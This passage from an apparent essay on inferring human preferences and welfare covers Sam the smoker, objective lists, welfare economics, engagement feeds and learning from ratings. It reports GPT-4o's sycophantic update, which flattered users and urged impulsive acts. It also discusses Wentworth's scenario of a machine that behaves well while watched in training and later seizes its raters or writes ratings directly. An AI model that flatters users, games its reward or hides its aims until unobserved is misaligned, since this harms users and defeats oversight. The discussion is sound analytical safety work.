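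Making the films representative, so that he sees surgery as often as smokers need it, would settle how often each film appears, but not how vivid to make it or how much the last ten years of a life should count against the next ten. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about attempts to clean up preferences in general. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and that can't be derived from the preferences themselves.

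Informed desires are still useful. Nearly everyone would agree that Lonnie shouldn't have the milk, and we don't need a subtle theory of information to see why. Problems arise when different, equally accurate ways of informing a person would leave them wanting different things.

### Naming the goods directly

We could say what is good for people in general and then see how much of it Sam has, instead of working out what is good for him from his desires. Philosophers use the word "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful as a means, such as money. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) traces the usual division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists to Parfit.

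Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for people in itself and only pain is bad. This differs from psychological hedonism, the theory that people always pursue what they expect to bring them the most pleasure. A hedonist about well-being can accept that Sam smokes without enjoying it, and say that he is worse off for it.

Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is the standard objection to hedonism. The machine would give its users whatever experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests that they care about actually having friends. A hedonist can answer that these people are attached to the life they have, or don't trust the machine. Even if people do want more than pleasure, the hedonist can say that they are wrong about what is good for them.

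On an objective list theory, several things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples included knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. Griffin's *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’* (1998) shows how a list can exclude irrelevant desires. Sam might want people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but their flourishing won't make his own life better, because it doesn't fall under happiness, knowledge, accomplishment, personal relations or anything else on the list. A list would exclude the radio man's habit in the same way.

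Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something. They include bodily health, practical reason, play, affiliation with other people and control over one's environment. She proposed the list as a basis for what governments owe their citizens, and it leaves them free not to use the opportunities. Amartya Sen, who developed the approach before her, noted that a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat.

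Guy Fletcher's list (2013) has six items. The table compares what these accounts imply for Sam.

| Account | What is good for Sam | What follows for his smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Informed desire | Whatever an informed Sam would want for him | Depends on what he cares about and how we inform him |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and freedom from pain | Bad if the illness, worry and shame outweigh the enjoyment |
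| Fletcher's list | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue | Bad if it costs him self-respect, or years in which he could have had the rest |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | Real opportunities for health, practical reason, affiliation and so on | He should be able to quit, and whether he does is up to him |

Health isn't on Fletcher's list, so on his account a short illness wouldn't make Sam's life go worse if it deprived him of none of the six goods. Unlike the other approaches, Nussbaum's would have Sam's friend try to make quitting possible for him, perhaps by finding a clinic or a treatment for the craving, and then leave him to decide. She would need to know whether the craving has left him unable to quit or only reluctant, which she can't tell from his record of smoking.

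### Short lists and long definitions

Fletcher's list is short only for readers who already know what the words mean. Picking six words from a vocabulary of 20,000 takes about 86 bits, less than a sentence of ordinary text, but a machine would also need definitions of those words. Suppose it has to count Sam's friends. The candidates are a colleague who lends him money, a neighbour who drops by because she is lonely, a man he hasn't spoken to for 15 years but would trust with his life, and a chatbot he talks to every night. A definition of friendship precise enough to decide such cases might run to many pages, and people would disagree about it.

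A machine trained on a lot of human writing may already have a usable concept of friendship, and the word alone might be enough to pick it out. Its designers would still have to check that the concept works when the machine uses it to make decisions. If the machine is told to increase friendship, a concept that works well in ordinary cases could fail in strange ones, for example by counting a thousand chatbots that remember someone's birthday as that person's friends.

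But we need to state the definition only once, however long it is. If it took a billion bits, that would be about an eighth of a bit for each of eight billion people. A list of goods could therefore be far simpler than a separate model of what each person wants, as long as the same list applies to everyone.

A list also needs a weight for each good, since a helper will often have to choose between them. The list may be long. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) started with more than 2,000 aspects of well-being, from the happiness of one's family to the honouring of one's traditions, and reduced them to 126. Putting 126 goods on a common scale takes 125 relative weights. Fixed weights aren't enough, because an extra point of health is usually worth more to someone who is ill. If the weights also differ from person to person, we again have to describe each person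 separately.

### How well goods predict choices

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked whether people choose what they think would make them happiest. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults and students at Cornell. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep with a job that paid $140,000 but left time for only six. Most respondents said which job they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier or more satisfying life. Others answered only one of these two questions, so the researchers could check whether asking both affected the answers.

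The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. If people split evenly between the options and mismatches are equally common in both directions, predicting one answer from the other saves only about 0.34 of the one bit needed to record each choice.

In all seven questions where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. Among the Cornell students who expected one of the two jobs to make them happier, 23% thought it would be the job with more sleep but would take the one with more money, while only 1% did the reverse.

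Benjamin and colleagues then asked the students how each option would affect 11 other things, including their health, their family's happiness, their social status and their sense of purpose. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in how strongly they leaned towards one option. The 11 other goods without it accounted for 21%, and all 12 together for 41%. After happiness, sense of purpose mattered most, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and status.

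Averages hide how much this depends on the decision.

| Decision | Variation explained by own happiness | With the 11 other goods added |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 56% | 58% |
| Socialising or sleep | 25% | 32% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 24% | 37% |

Students were asked about choosing between a practical career and one that followed their interest. Of those who expected a difference in happiness, 35% would choose the practical career even though they thought they would be happier following their interest. Expected happiness predicts choices of snacks better than choices of careers, although careers matter more to how a life goes. Adding the other goods improves prediction most where happiness predicts worst, but all 12 goods together still left 63% of the variation in career choices unexplained.

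These figures are limited because the choices were hypothetical and people reported the happiness they expected, not what they later felt. Asking each person both questions may also have exaggerated the gap between the answers, which was about a third smaller when different people answered each question. More importantly, the students themselves judged how each option would affect their purpose or status. A helper with the same list of goods who had to make those judgements for them would presumably predict less well.

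The results can't show that hedonism is false either. A hedonist will say that the students who chose money over happiness chose badly. Few of them agreed. When the researchers asked about mismatches in their answers, only 7% said these would have been mistakes, although 23% expected to regret them. The surveys also asked many respondents which option they would want themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases this differed from what they thought they would choose.

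In Denver, answers to a question about life satisfaction explained 65% of the variation in choices, compared with 55% for a question about feeling happy in a typical week. One possible reason is that people judge their satisfaction by whether they are getting what they want. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that theories that equate well-being with life satisfaction are a kind of desire theory, about global desires. If so, it isn't surprising that satisfaction tracks choice more closely than feelings do, and its success in predicting choices doesn't support hedonism.

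The 2025 survey compared far more goods. In its May version, 3,358 people made over a million choices between small improvements, or small losses, in two aspects of their lives. They had already rated each aspect from 0 to 100, so they might choose between raising one from 58 to 62 and raising another from 40 to 43. Benjamin and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much a point of each aspect was worth. Children's health came first, at 67 times the average. Life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average, and status was near the bottom. Another version of the abstract reports 896 respondents and a similar ranking, with family, money and health on top.

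People may rank their children's health first and status last partly because that ranking sounds better. The researchers measured how socially desirable each aspect was and found that this accounted for only 15% of the variation in the estimated values. Status ranked low here, yet in the Cornell results it helped predict what students would choose. The studies used different people and different questions, so neither refutes the other, but together they suggest that the weights depend a good deal on how researchers ask the questions.

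Using these weights also changes what kind of theory the list belongs to. If friendship counts for as much as people's choices imply, then their preferences set the value of each good, and a person with the radio man's habits could give radios a high weight. Someone who believes in an objective list needs another source for the weights, and there is no agreed method for finding one.

### Who decides what goes on the list?

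A list of human goods can look arbitrary, and we may want to know why Fletcher's includes friendship but not radios. He replies that it is easy to confuse which things are good for people with what makes them good, and that a list answers only the first question. Every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, including hedonism, which lists pleasure as the only good. A hedonist will struggle to say why pleasure is good for people, except that it obviously is.

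This reply puts the list on the same footing as its rivals, but the list still has six unexplained items where hedonism has one, so hedonism would win if we judged theories of well-being only by length. The reason to prefer a longer list is that it fits our judgements about particular cases, like the experience machine, so the list is only as reliable as those judgements. Some philosophers try to do better by deriving the list from human nature, on the view that the good life develops the capacities that make us human, but they then have to explain why our capacity for cruelty isn't one of them.

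People also disagree about what is good. Sam's doctor would put health near the top, while his friend might not list it at all. Nussbaum hoped that people with very different religions and philosophies could endorse the same list for political purposes, because each entry is general enough for them to fill in differently. A monk and a footballer, for example, can both value bodily health. The 2025 survey study gives her some support, since it found little difference between demographic groups in what people valued, but it also found large differences within groups. Two women of the same age and income may weigh family against freedom quite differently, and a helper can't tell from a general list which of them to imitate when advising a third.

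Agreement also doesn't prove that something is good. If a whole society thought that obedience was good for women, a survey there would find it near the top of the list. Nussbaum was especially concerned with cases like this, in which people have adapted their desires to what they can get, and they were one of her reasons for not relying on desires.

The objection that worries most people is paternalism. If health is good for Sam whatever he wants, a powerful helper might take away his cigarettes and lock him in. Defenders of lists answer that something can be good for Sam without anyone having the right to force it on him. His friend can think smoking is bad for him and still think it's his decision. A list can also include freedom, as Nussbaum's does.

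The first half of that answer seems right to me, but it doesn't protect Sam from a machine whose only instruction is to do what is good for him. Someone would have to give the machine a separate rule about when to leave him alone, because if freedom were just another weighted good, a large enough gain in health would outweigh it. Desire theories have the same problem, since a helper acting on what an informed Sam would want could also lock the door and tell him that he would choose this if he were better informed.

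A related complaint is that Sam's life might count as good according to a list even if he feels no enthusiasm for it. Fletcher replies that the goods on his list already involve the person's attitudes. Sam can't have a friend he doesn't care about, or be happy without feeling anything. This reply works for friendship and happiness, but it makes the list less independent of what people want. It works less well for health or knowledge, which may be why people are more suspicious of lists that include them.

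### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent human values in more detail than a preference ordering does, without imposing a particular list of goods. A preference ordering records that Sam ranks quitting above smoking, but not whether he wants to quit for his health, to please his doctor or because everyone at work has quit. Writing values down as plain text also has problems. Suppose a system's written principles tell it to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system has no fixed way to decide whether helping means giving the answers, explaining the ideas or refusing.

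They propose using what they call thick models of value. Such a model limits what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence, but leaves open which values people hold. The paper groups the possible limits under four headings. A model could accept only values of a certain form, for instance those that people treat as part of living well and not as a means to something else. It could require that a value has grown out of real situations or practices. It could require that a value stay useful from many points of view, as honesty does. Or it could accept a new value only if that value improves on an old one, perhaps by correcting an error or by explaining when honesty should give way to tact.

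The paper's main example is a method called moral graph elicitation, from Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing how to respond, and records answers such as whether the response is kind or supportive. If it asked for preferences instead, people would disagree about whether she should have the abortion, and if it asked for principles, they would give slogans. In the 2024 study that introduced the method, about 89% of the 500 American participants said they felt well represented by the process.

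That is encouraging, especially on such a divisive subject, but people can feel well represented by a poor account of what they value. People who disagree about abortion can all endorse compassion and still disagree about what a compassionate adviser would say. The method may have found real agreement, or it may have postponed the disagreement until someone applies the value.

For Sam, a thick model could record that he wants to quit to be around for his sister, and that he smokes to get through stressful days. Including these reasons would affect predictions as well as advice. If his sister moved in with him, a model that included his reason for quitting might forecast a new attempt, while a model with only the ranking would not. Researchers could test this by building both kinds of model for the same people and comparing their forecasts after a change in circumstances. They could also count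 the bits needed to state each model. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, so it has had few tests of this kind.

They also argue that nobody can learn preferences without a theory of value, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons and no other way to tell which are worth asking about. I think this is an overstatement. The 126 aspects in the 2025 survey make 7,875 pairs, and a statistician who only wanted good forecasts could choose the most informative pairs without any view about which aspects were worth having. She would need some way of describing the options, which would limit what she could find, but that is a weaker requirement than a theory of what is good.

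Any limit on what counts as a value is itself a normative assumption, as Edelman and colleagues more or less say when they call for models that take a stance. They would leave out acquiring wealth, for example, because it is a means to other ends. Yet people in the surveys kept choosing money over happiness, and in 2025 financial security ranked near the top of what they wanted. One could call security an end and wealth a means, as the 2025 survey in effect did. But a person who keeps saving long after she has enough for any emergency may want the money itself, and the model's designer has to decide whether to record this as a value or as a habit like the radio man's.

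## Predicting choices and judging welfare

A woman may keep saving long after she has enough, either because she wants the money or out of habit. Some economists would refuse to decide which. They would use her past saving to predict what she will do when interest rates change. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, when other economists had begun to use brain scans and measures of happiness.

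According to the blog Noahpinion (2015), some critics didn't mind economists borrowing ideas from psychology to build a model. They objected to using findings about the brain to confirm or reject economic models, or to set new standards of welfare, such as happiness. An economic model of Sam implies that he will choose as if he were maximising some utility function. The model doesn't describe how his brain reaches the choice, so a brain scan can't refute it, but his later choices might.

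They also defined welfare by choice. An economist who calls an option better for Sam means only that Sam would choose it. Economists can use that definition to check whether a market leaves people with goods they would rather swap, without claiming to know how anyone should live. They can also estimate how much less Sam will smoke if a pack costs a dollar more, but on this view they cannot say whether smoking less would be good for him.

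This position is consistent, and it avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by not looking for wants behind behaviour. But "better for Sam" then has no normative content, because it only restates a prediction about what he'll choose.

A review on Econlib (2006) agreed that results in one field can't contradict a field that studies something else, but economists and psychologists often study the same thing. If psychologists find that smokers underestimate how hard it is to quit, that bears directly on an economic model in which smokers plan ahead correctly. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because parts of it have content that no general choice procedure could reveal. Beliefs may be an example, since Sam's choices could all be the same whether Sam trusts patches or doubts them.

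### Choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, kept choice as the standard of welfare but made room for people who choose inconsistently. On their criterion, *x* is better for a person than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. "Never" covers every framing, such as the order of the menu or the time at which the person has to decide. If C(*S*, *f*) is what the person chooses from the options *S* under the framing *f*, then

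*x* P\* *y* if *y* is not in C(*S*, *f*) for any *f* and any *S* that contains both *x* and *y*.

Suppose Sam's sister can have cake or fruit with her lunch at one o'clock. If she orders at nine, just after breakfast, she picks fruit. If she decides at one, when she is hungry, she picks cake. She would eat at the same time and be just as hungry in both cases, so it is hard to remove the conflict by treating the options at nine and at one as different outcomes. Since she has chosen each dessert over the other, the criterion doesn't rank them. But if she would take either dessert over nothing whenever she decides, the criterion ranks both above nothing, which still gives the canteen a little guidance.

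The criterion's rankings also can't be circular. Herb, the investor, chooses Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat when he compares them in pairs. Suppose he takes Fiat when offered all three. He then never takes Renault when he could have Fiat, or Volkswagen when he could have Renault, so the criterion ranks Fiat above Renault and Renault above Volkswagen. But he takes Volkswagen over Fiat when offered only those two, and Fiat when offered all three, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. Whichever share he takes from the three, the criterion can't rank another above it, so the rankings can't form a circle.

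Bernheim and Rangel describe their criterion as the most discerning one that never overrules choice. Any rule that ranked fruit above cake would have to treat the sister's choice at one o'clock as a mistake. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends this caution by pointing out that the alternatives rely on assumptions that may be impossible to verify about people's underlying objectives and how those objectives lead to choices.

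A single mistaken choice is enough to remove a ranking between two options. If someone picks the better option 99% of the time and the worse one by accident the other 1%, the chance that she makes no mistakes is about 37% over 100 choices and under 1% over 500. With Steiner's measure of competence, more data can justify a more detailed model, whereas here, once a person has faced two options, more data can remove a ranking between them but never add one.

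Because Sam went ten days without cigarettes, the criterion likewise doesn't rank smoking above abstaining. If his craving grew until he smoked every day, however we framed the choice, smoking would count as better for him, no matter how much he regretted it. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that Sam might still abstain if he could commit a month ahead, and that this choice would count too, but that changes the ranking only if somebody offers him the commitment and he takes it.

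They also allow refinements, in which an adviser discards choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step in front of cars because they look left for traffic, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. In the dessert example, an adviser could discard the choice Sam's sister made at one o'clock because hunger distorted it, which would make fruit better for her. The adviser could instead discard her choice at nine because she couldn't imagine how hungry she would be, which would make cake better. Her choices don't show which refinement to use.

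### Two models of one dessert

Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti argued in 2014 that economists need a model of how choices arise before they can judge welfare. Without one, they can misjudge it even when a person's choices are perfectly consistent. Suppose a canteen keeps its soup behind a pillar, and a customer who has never noticed the soup always buys a sandwich. She never chooses soup when a sandwich is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks the sandwich higher unless someone discards her choices. A model that includes attention would leave open whether she prefers soup.

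A model can also rank the cake and the fruit. Suppose the fruit gives Sam's sister 5 points of enjoyment at lunch and 4 points of better health later, while the cake gives 8 points of enjoyment and no health benefit. Suppose also that when she decides at lunch, she gives later benefits only half their weight. The fruit then seems worth 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so she takes the cake. At nine o'clock, the enjoyment and the health benefit are both in the future, so she weights them equally, compares 9 with 8, and orders the fruit. On this model, the fruit is better for her and choosing the cake is a lapse.

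But she might have no such bias and simply underestimate her appetite. Suppose the cake really gives her 10 points when she's hungry, but after breakfast she expects only 8. She orders fruit at nine because 9 is more than 8, and takes cake at one because 10 is more than 9. Both models predict both choices perfectly, but in this one cake is better for her and the early order is the mistake.

We could tell the two models apart by asking her to order at nine on a day when she has skipped breakfast. If she underestimates her appetite only when she's full, she should order cake, while the other model still predicts fruit. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen ran an experiment much like this with office workers in Amsterdam in 1998 and found signs of both effects. Hungry workers chose unhealthy snacks for the following week more often, and many who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched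 when the time came.

Better experiments can therefore narrow down how choices arise, but they can't show that giving later health half its weight is a mistake rather than simply what she cares about at lunch. Anyone who uses the first model to advise her has to assume it is a mistake.

### The rational agent inside

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 to this way of correcting choices, which they call preference purification. With this method, an economist works out what a person would have chosen with perfect reasoning, attention and self-control. They argued that it assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that causes the errors.

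To test the assumption, they imagined someone called SuperReasoner, who makes no mistakes of reasoning. He might feel like cake if the canteen puts the cake at the front, and like fruit if it puts the fruit there instead. Neither feeling is an error, so removing errors doesn't uncover a stable preference between the two.

The objection is convincing for desserts but weaker for the visitor who looks the wrong way, or for Williams's man who is about to drink petrol because he thinks it's gin. We can see what each of them wants by correcting one false belief, without assuming that the rest of their preferences are consistent. Sam's case falls in between. If he thinks patches don't work, someone can correct him, but his pleasure in a cigarette and his shame afterwards aren't mistakes about anything.

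Sugden thinks economists should value people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. By that standard, a canteen that offers both desserts has done enough. But someone still has to decide which dessert goes at the front, and that kind of decision is most of the work of a company that ranks millions of posts.

### More engagement, less welfare

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan start *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) with a guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips at a party. The host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away. They then ask what happens to a social media company that makes the same mistake. They assume the company cares only about its users' welfare, so that greed can't explain the result.

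In this model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability *p*, a post hooks the impulsive self and the user goes on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of *v* from each post and loses *W* by not doing something else. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it, but it can't leave until a post fails to hook the impulsive self.

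The expected number of posts in a session is

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the reflective self's expected gain is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first part of each formula covers the time when the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the scrolling that follows. If *S* would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows the results for *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

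| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self | Posts per session | Gain to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As the posts become more moreish, sessions get longer and the user gains less from them. The company can lengthen sessions this way to an average of at most 15 posts, at which point the user gains nothing. If the posts become any more moreish, the user quits altogether. The model may explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

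Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If the company instead made its posts interesting for longer, by raising *q* from 0.8 to 8/9 with *p* at zero, sessions would again average nine posts, but the gain would be 18 rather than 6. A company that sees only how long people stay can't tell these cases apart.

Moreishness is not always bad, either. Suppose a change that makes posts more moreish also makes them more valuable, so that *v* = 3 + 0.8*p*. The gain rises from 10 to 11 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at about 0.93, when sessions average nearly 19 posts. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only until *p* reaches 0.5, and session lengths alone don't show when that point has passed.

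Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This reflective self resembles the inner rational agent that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe, and someone who enjoys an idle evening of videos might disagree that only her reflective self's opinion counts. The model also assumes she can foresee how much an average visit is worth to her. If she always expects to stop after five posts, she may never quit, and then the company won't get even the warning that her quitting would give.

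### Asking Twitter users

A company could get more information by asking people which posts they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with Twitter users in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

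Twitter's algorithm predicted actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet, and earlier experiments at the company had shown that it increased the time people spent on the site. Yet participants liked the tweets it chose only slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, participants preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

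The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because a company needs readers to come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

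The researchers also built each person a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but most of the improvement came from removing attacks on the reader's own side and tweets by political opponents. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. People's considered answers may be a better guide to what they want than their clicks, but some people want to hear only from those who agree with them.

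These results come from one moment in 2023 and from paid online participants who were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Half the tweets available for the third feed came from the engagement algorithm, so a company with millions of tweets to choose from might do better.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap after Twitter became X. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 715 American users about their values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then checked which posts the algorithm promoted. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. This second correlation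 was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Replies may explain part of this. People usually liked or reposted things that fitted their values, but for posts they replied to, the fit was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Only 6.8% of the recorded reactions were replies, but X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction counted as one like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 reactions with usable labels, from 149 people, and they call for an experiment to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

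Companies may be able to change their feeds without making them much less enjoyable for users. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that gave less room to toxic posts and the most prolific users. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they still enjoyed the platform.

### The thumbs-up button

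Chatbot companies also learn from users' reactions. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the update's changes together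 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then repeated the problem in its tests, when it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users seemed to like it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

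The update combined several changes, including to ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found more direct evidence that people approve of flattery that may harm them. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

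### Good answers and answers labelled good

Steiner described the general problem in 2021. Suppose we train a machine on examples that people have labelled good or bad, and it learns to predict the labels perfectly. It has then learned that "good" means whatever gets people to label something good. If it can act, it may find easier ways to get that label than doing good, such as putting a pleasant picture in front of the camera through which people judge its work.

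He compared this with a machine that models people as fallible agents with beliefs and desires. It also starts by looking for regularities in signs of approval, but it searches for simple wants that explain much of what people do, rather than for whatever best predicts the next button press. It may predict button presses less well, but it can represent the difference between what is good and what people labelled good by mistake.

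An example with invented numbers shows how prediction and advice can differ. Suppose Sam asks a chatbot for help with quitting, and half its answers are helpful. Half of the helpful answers are flattering, as are half of the unhelpful ones.

| Answer | Chance that Sam presses thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Helpful and flattering | 95% |
| Helpful and plain | 75% |
| Unhelpful and flattering | 80% |
| Unhelpful and plain | 20% |

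A model that takes account of flattery needs about 0.64 bits to record each of Sam's ratings. A simpler model, which assumes that Sam wants help and usually approves when he gets it, needs about 0.80 bits. It gives helpful answers an 85% chance of a thumbs-up and unhelpful ones a 50% chance. But if the chatbot has to choose between a plain, helpful answer and a flattering, useless one, the better predictor ranks the useless answer higher, while the simpler model ranks the helpful one higher.

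Favoring simpler models protects Sam only while data are scarce. If describing the effect of flattery takes 20 more bits, the better predictor gives the shorter total description after about 118 ratings, and ChatGPT's users produce far more ratings than that. Steiner therefore also needs his restriction to agent-shaped models. A detailed agent-shaped model could still include flattery in two ways. Sam might want help but judge it poorly when someone flatters him, or he might want both help and flattery. Both versions can give exactly the four percentages in the table.

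Most of us would choose the first version for someone trying to quit smoking. We might choose the second for someone who shows a friend a poem and hopes to hear that it is lovely. The ratings don't distinguish between these cases, so the machine would have to get the distinction from other information about people, or from being told.

### When the best predictor includes the errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, listed the obstacles to preventing this in 2022. One is that people who rate a machine's behaviour make systematic errors, which he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The model that best predicts their ratings therefore includes the errors. Favouring short descriptions filters out noise but not these errors, because they recur. One reader gave the example of asking how much we should spend to save a child from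 leukaemia. Many people will answer that no cost is too high, though no hospital could act on that.

Yudkowsky concluded that a machine which perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. In the 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asked why a slightly wrong model of our values would lead to extinction, rather than just the loss of some value in some places.

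John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, answered that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere, but he thought human ratings were spectacularly wrong in many situations, especially ones a powerful machine could bring about. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95% of the day in queues but remember mostly the rides, so even an honest rating misses most of what the day was like. A powerful enough machine seeking high ratings might lock its raters into suits that press the thumbs-up button for them, or enter high ratings in the database directly.

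Wentworth expected a machine rewarded for high ratings to understand human happiness well. But whenever making people happy and getting high ratings require different actions during training, getting high ratings earns more reward, so training would favour that goal.

Tyre replied that raters would surely punish any attempt to seize them, at least in simulations. Wentworth thought a machine that understood its training could avoid seizing simulated people because the real raters would mark it down, then seize the real raters when it got the chance. Tyre wasn't fully persuaded, because a machine might learn that hurting people is bad before it knows anything about how its ratings are produced, and keep that value later. For this to work, it would have to generalise from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to respecting people's bodies, but not so far that it cared only about the process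 behind its ratings. Tyre thought this was possible but hard to rely on.

Part of the disagreement is about how hard the machine optimises. A commenter described a rating as the sum of true value and an error. If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, picking the highest-rated plan from ever larger sets keeps finding better plans. This can hold even when extreme errors are somewhat more common, provided that extremes of both are rare enough and the error is independent of the value. Another commenter rejected the assumption of independence, arguing that when a plan deceives the raters, its error is large because the plan is bad. For GPT-4o, the error and the value were clearly related, since the flattery that raised the ratings also made the advice worse.

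A machine could optimise less hard, for example by choosing at random from the best-rated 1% of ordinary plans. Steiner agreed that such a machine would be less likely to pick a plan that only fools the raters, but he thought it would be too weak to solve problems that people find difficult.

Tyre also asked whether the problem would disappear if the raters knew everything. Wentworth said it mostly would, because training would no longer reward the machine for choosing high ratings over people's happiness. But if the two had always gone together in training, the machine could have learned to pursue either one, and the raters would find out which only when happiness and ratings diverged.

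## Using people's own views on how they should be modelled

We can't tell from Sam's ratings of a chatbot whether he wants flattery or just falls for it, but he may have an opinion about that. He may also ask anyone who models him to treat his craving for cigarettes as an addiction rather than as something he wants. Steiner thought a machine should take such requests into account. People have preferences about how much detail others use to describe them and which of their habits others count as wants, and a machine that learns preferences should learn these too.

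Steiner's term "meta-preferences" covers wanting to have or lose a particular want, and also preferences about how other people or machines infer what someone wants and settle conflicts between those wants. Philosophers more often discuss the first kind. In 1971, for example, Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug and also wants not to want it.

*Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk by Steiner, listed three things we might mean by saying that a smoker has a meta-preference against smoking. The smoker might take a pill that stopped them smoking. They might feel and talk like someone who wants to quit. Or, if they were training a very capable AI, they might change its code so that it didn't count smoking as one of their real preferences. Steiner thought these had no shared essence, only a shared pattern. One can also be present without another, since a smoker could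 talk about quitting every evening and still refuse the pill.

### What Sam's request rules out

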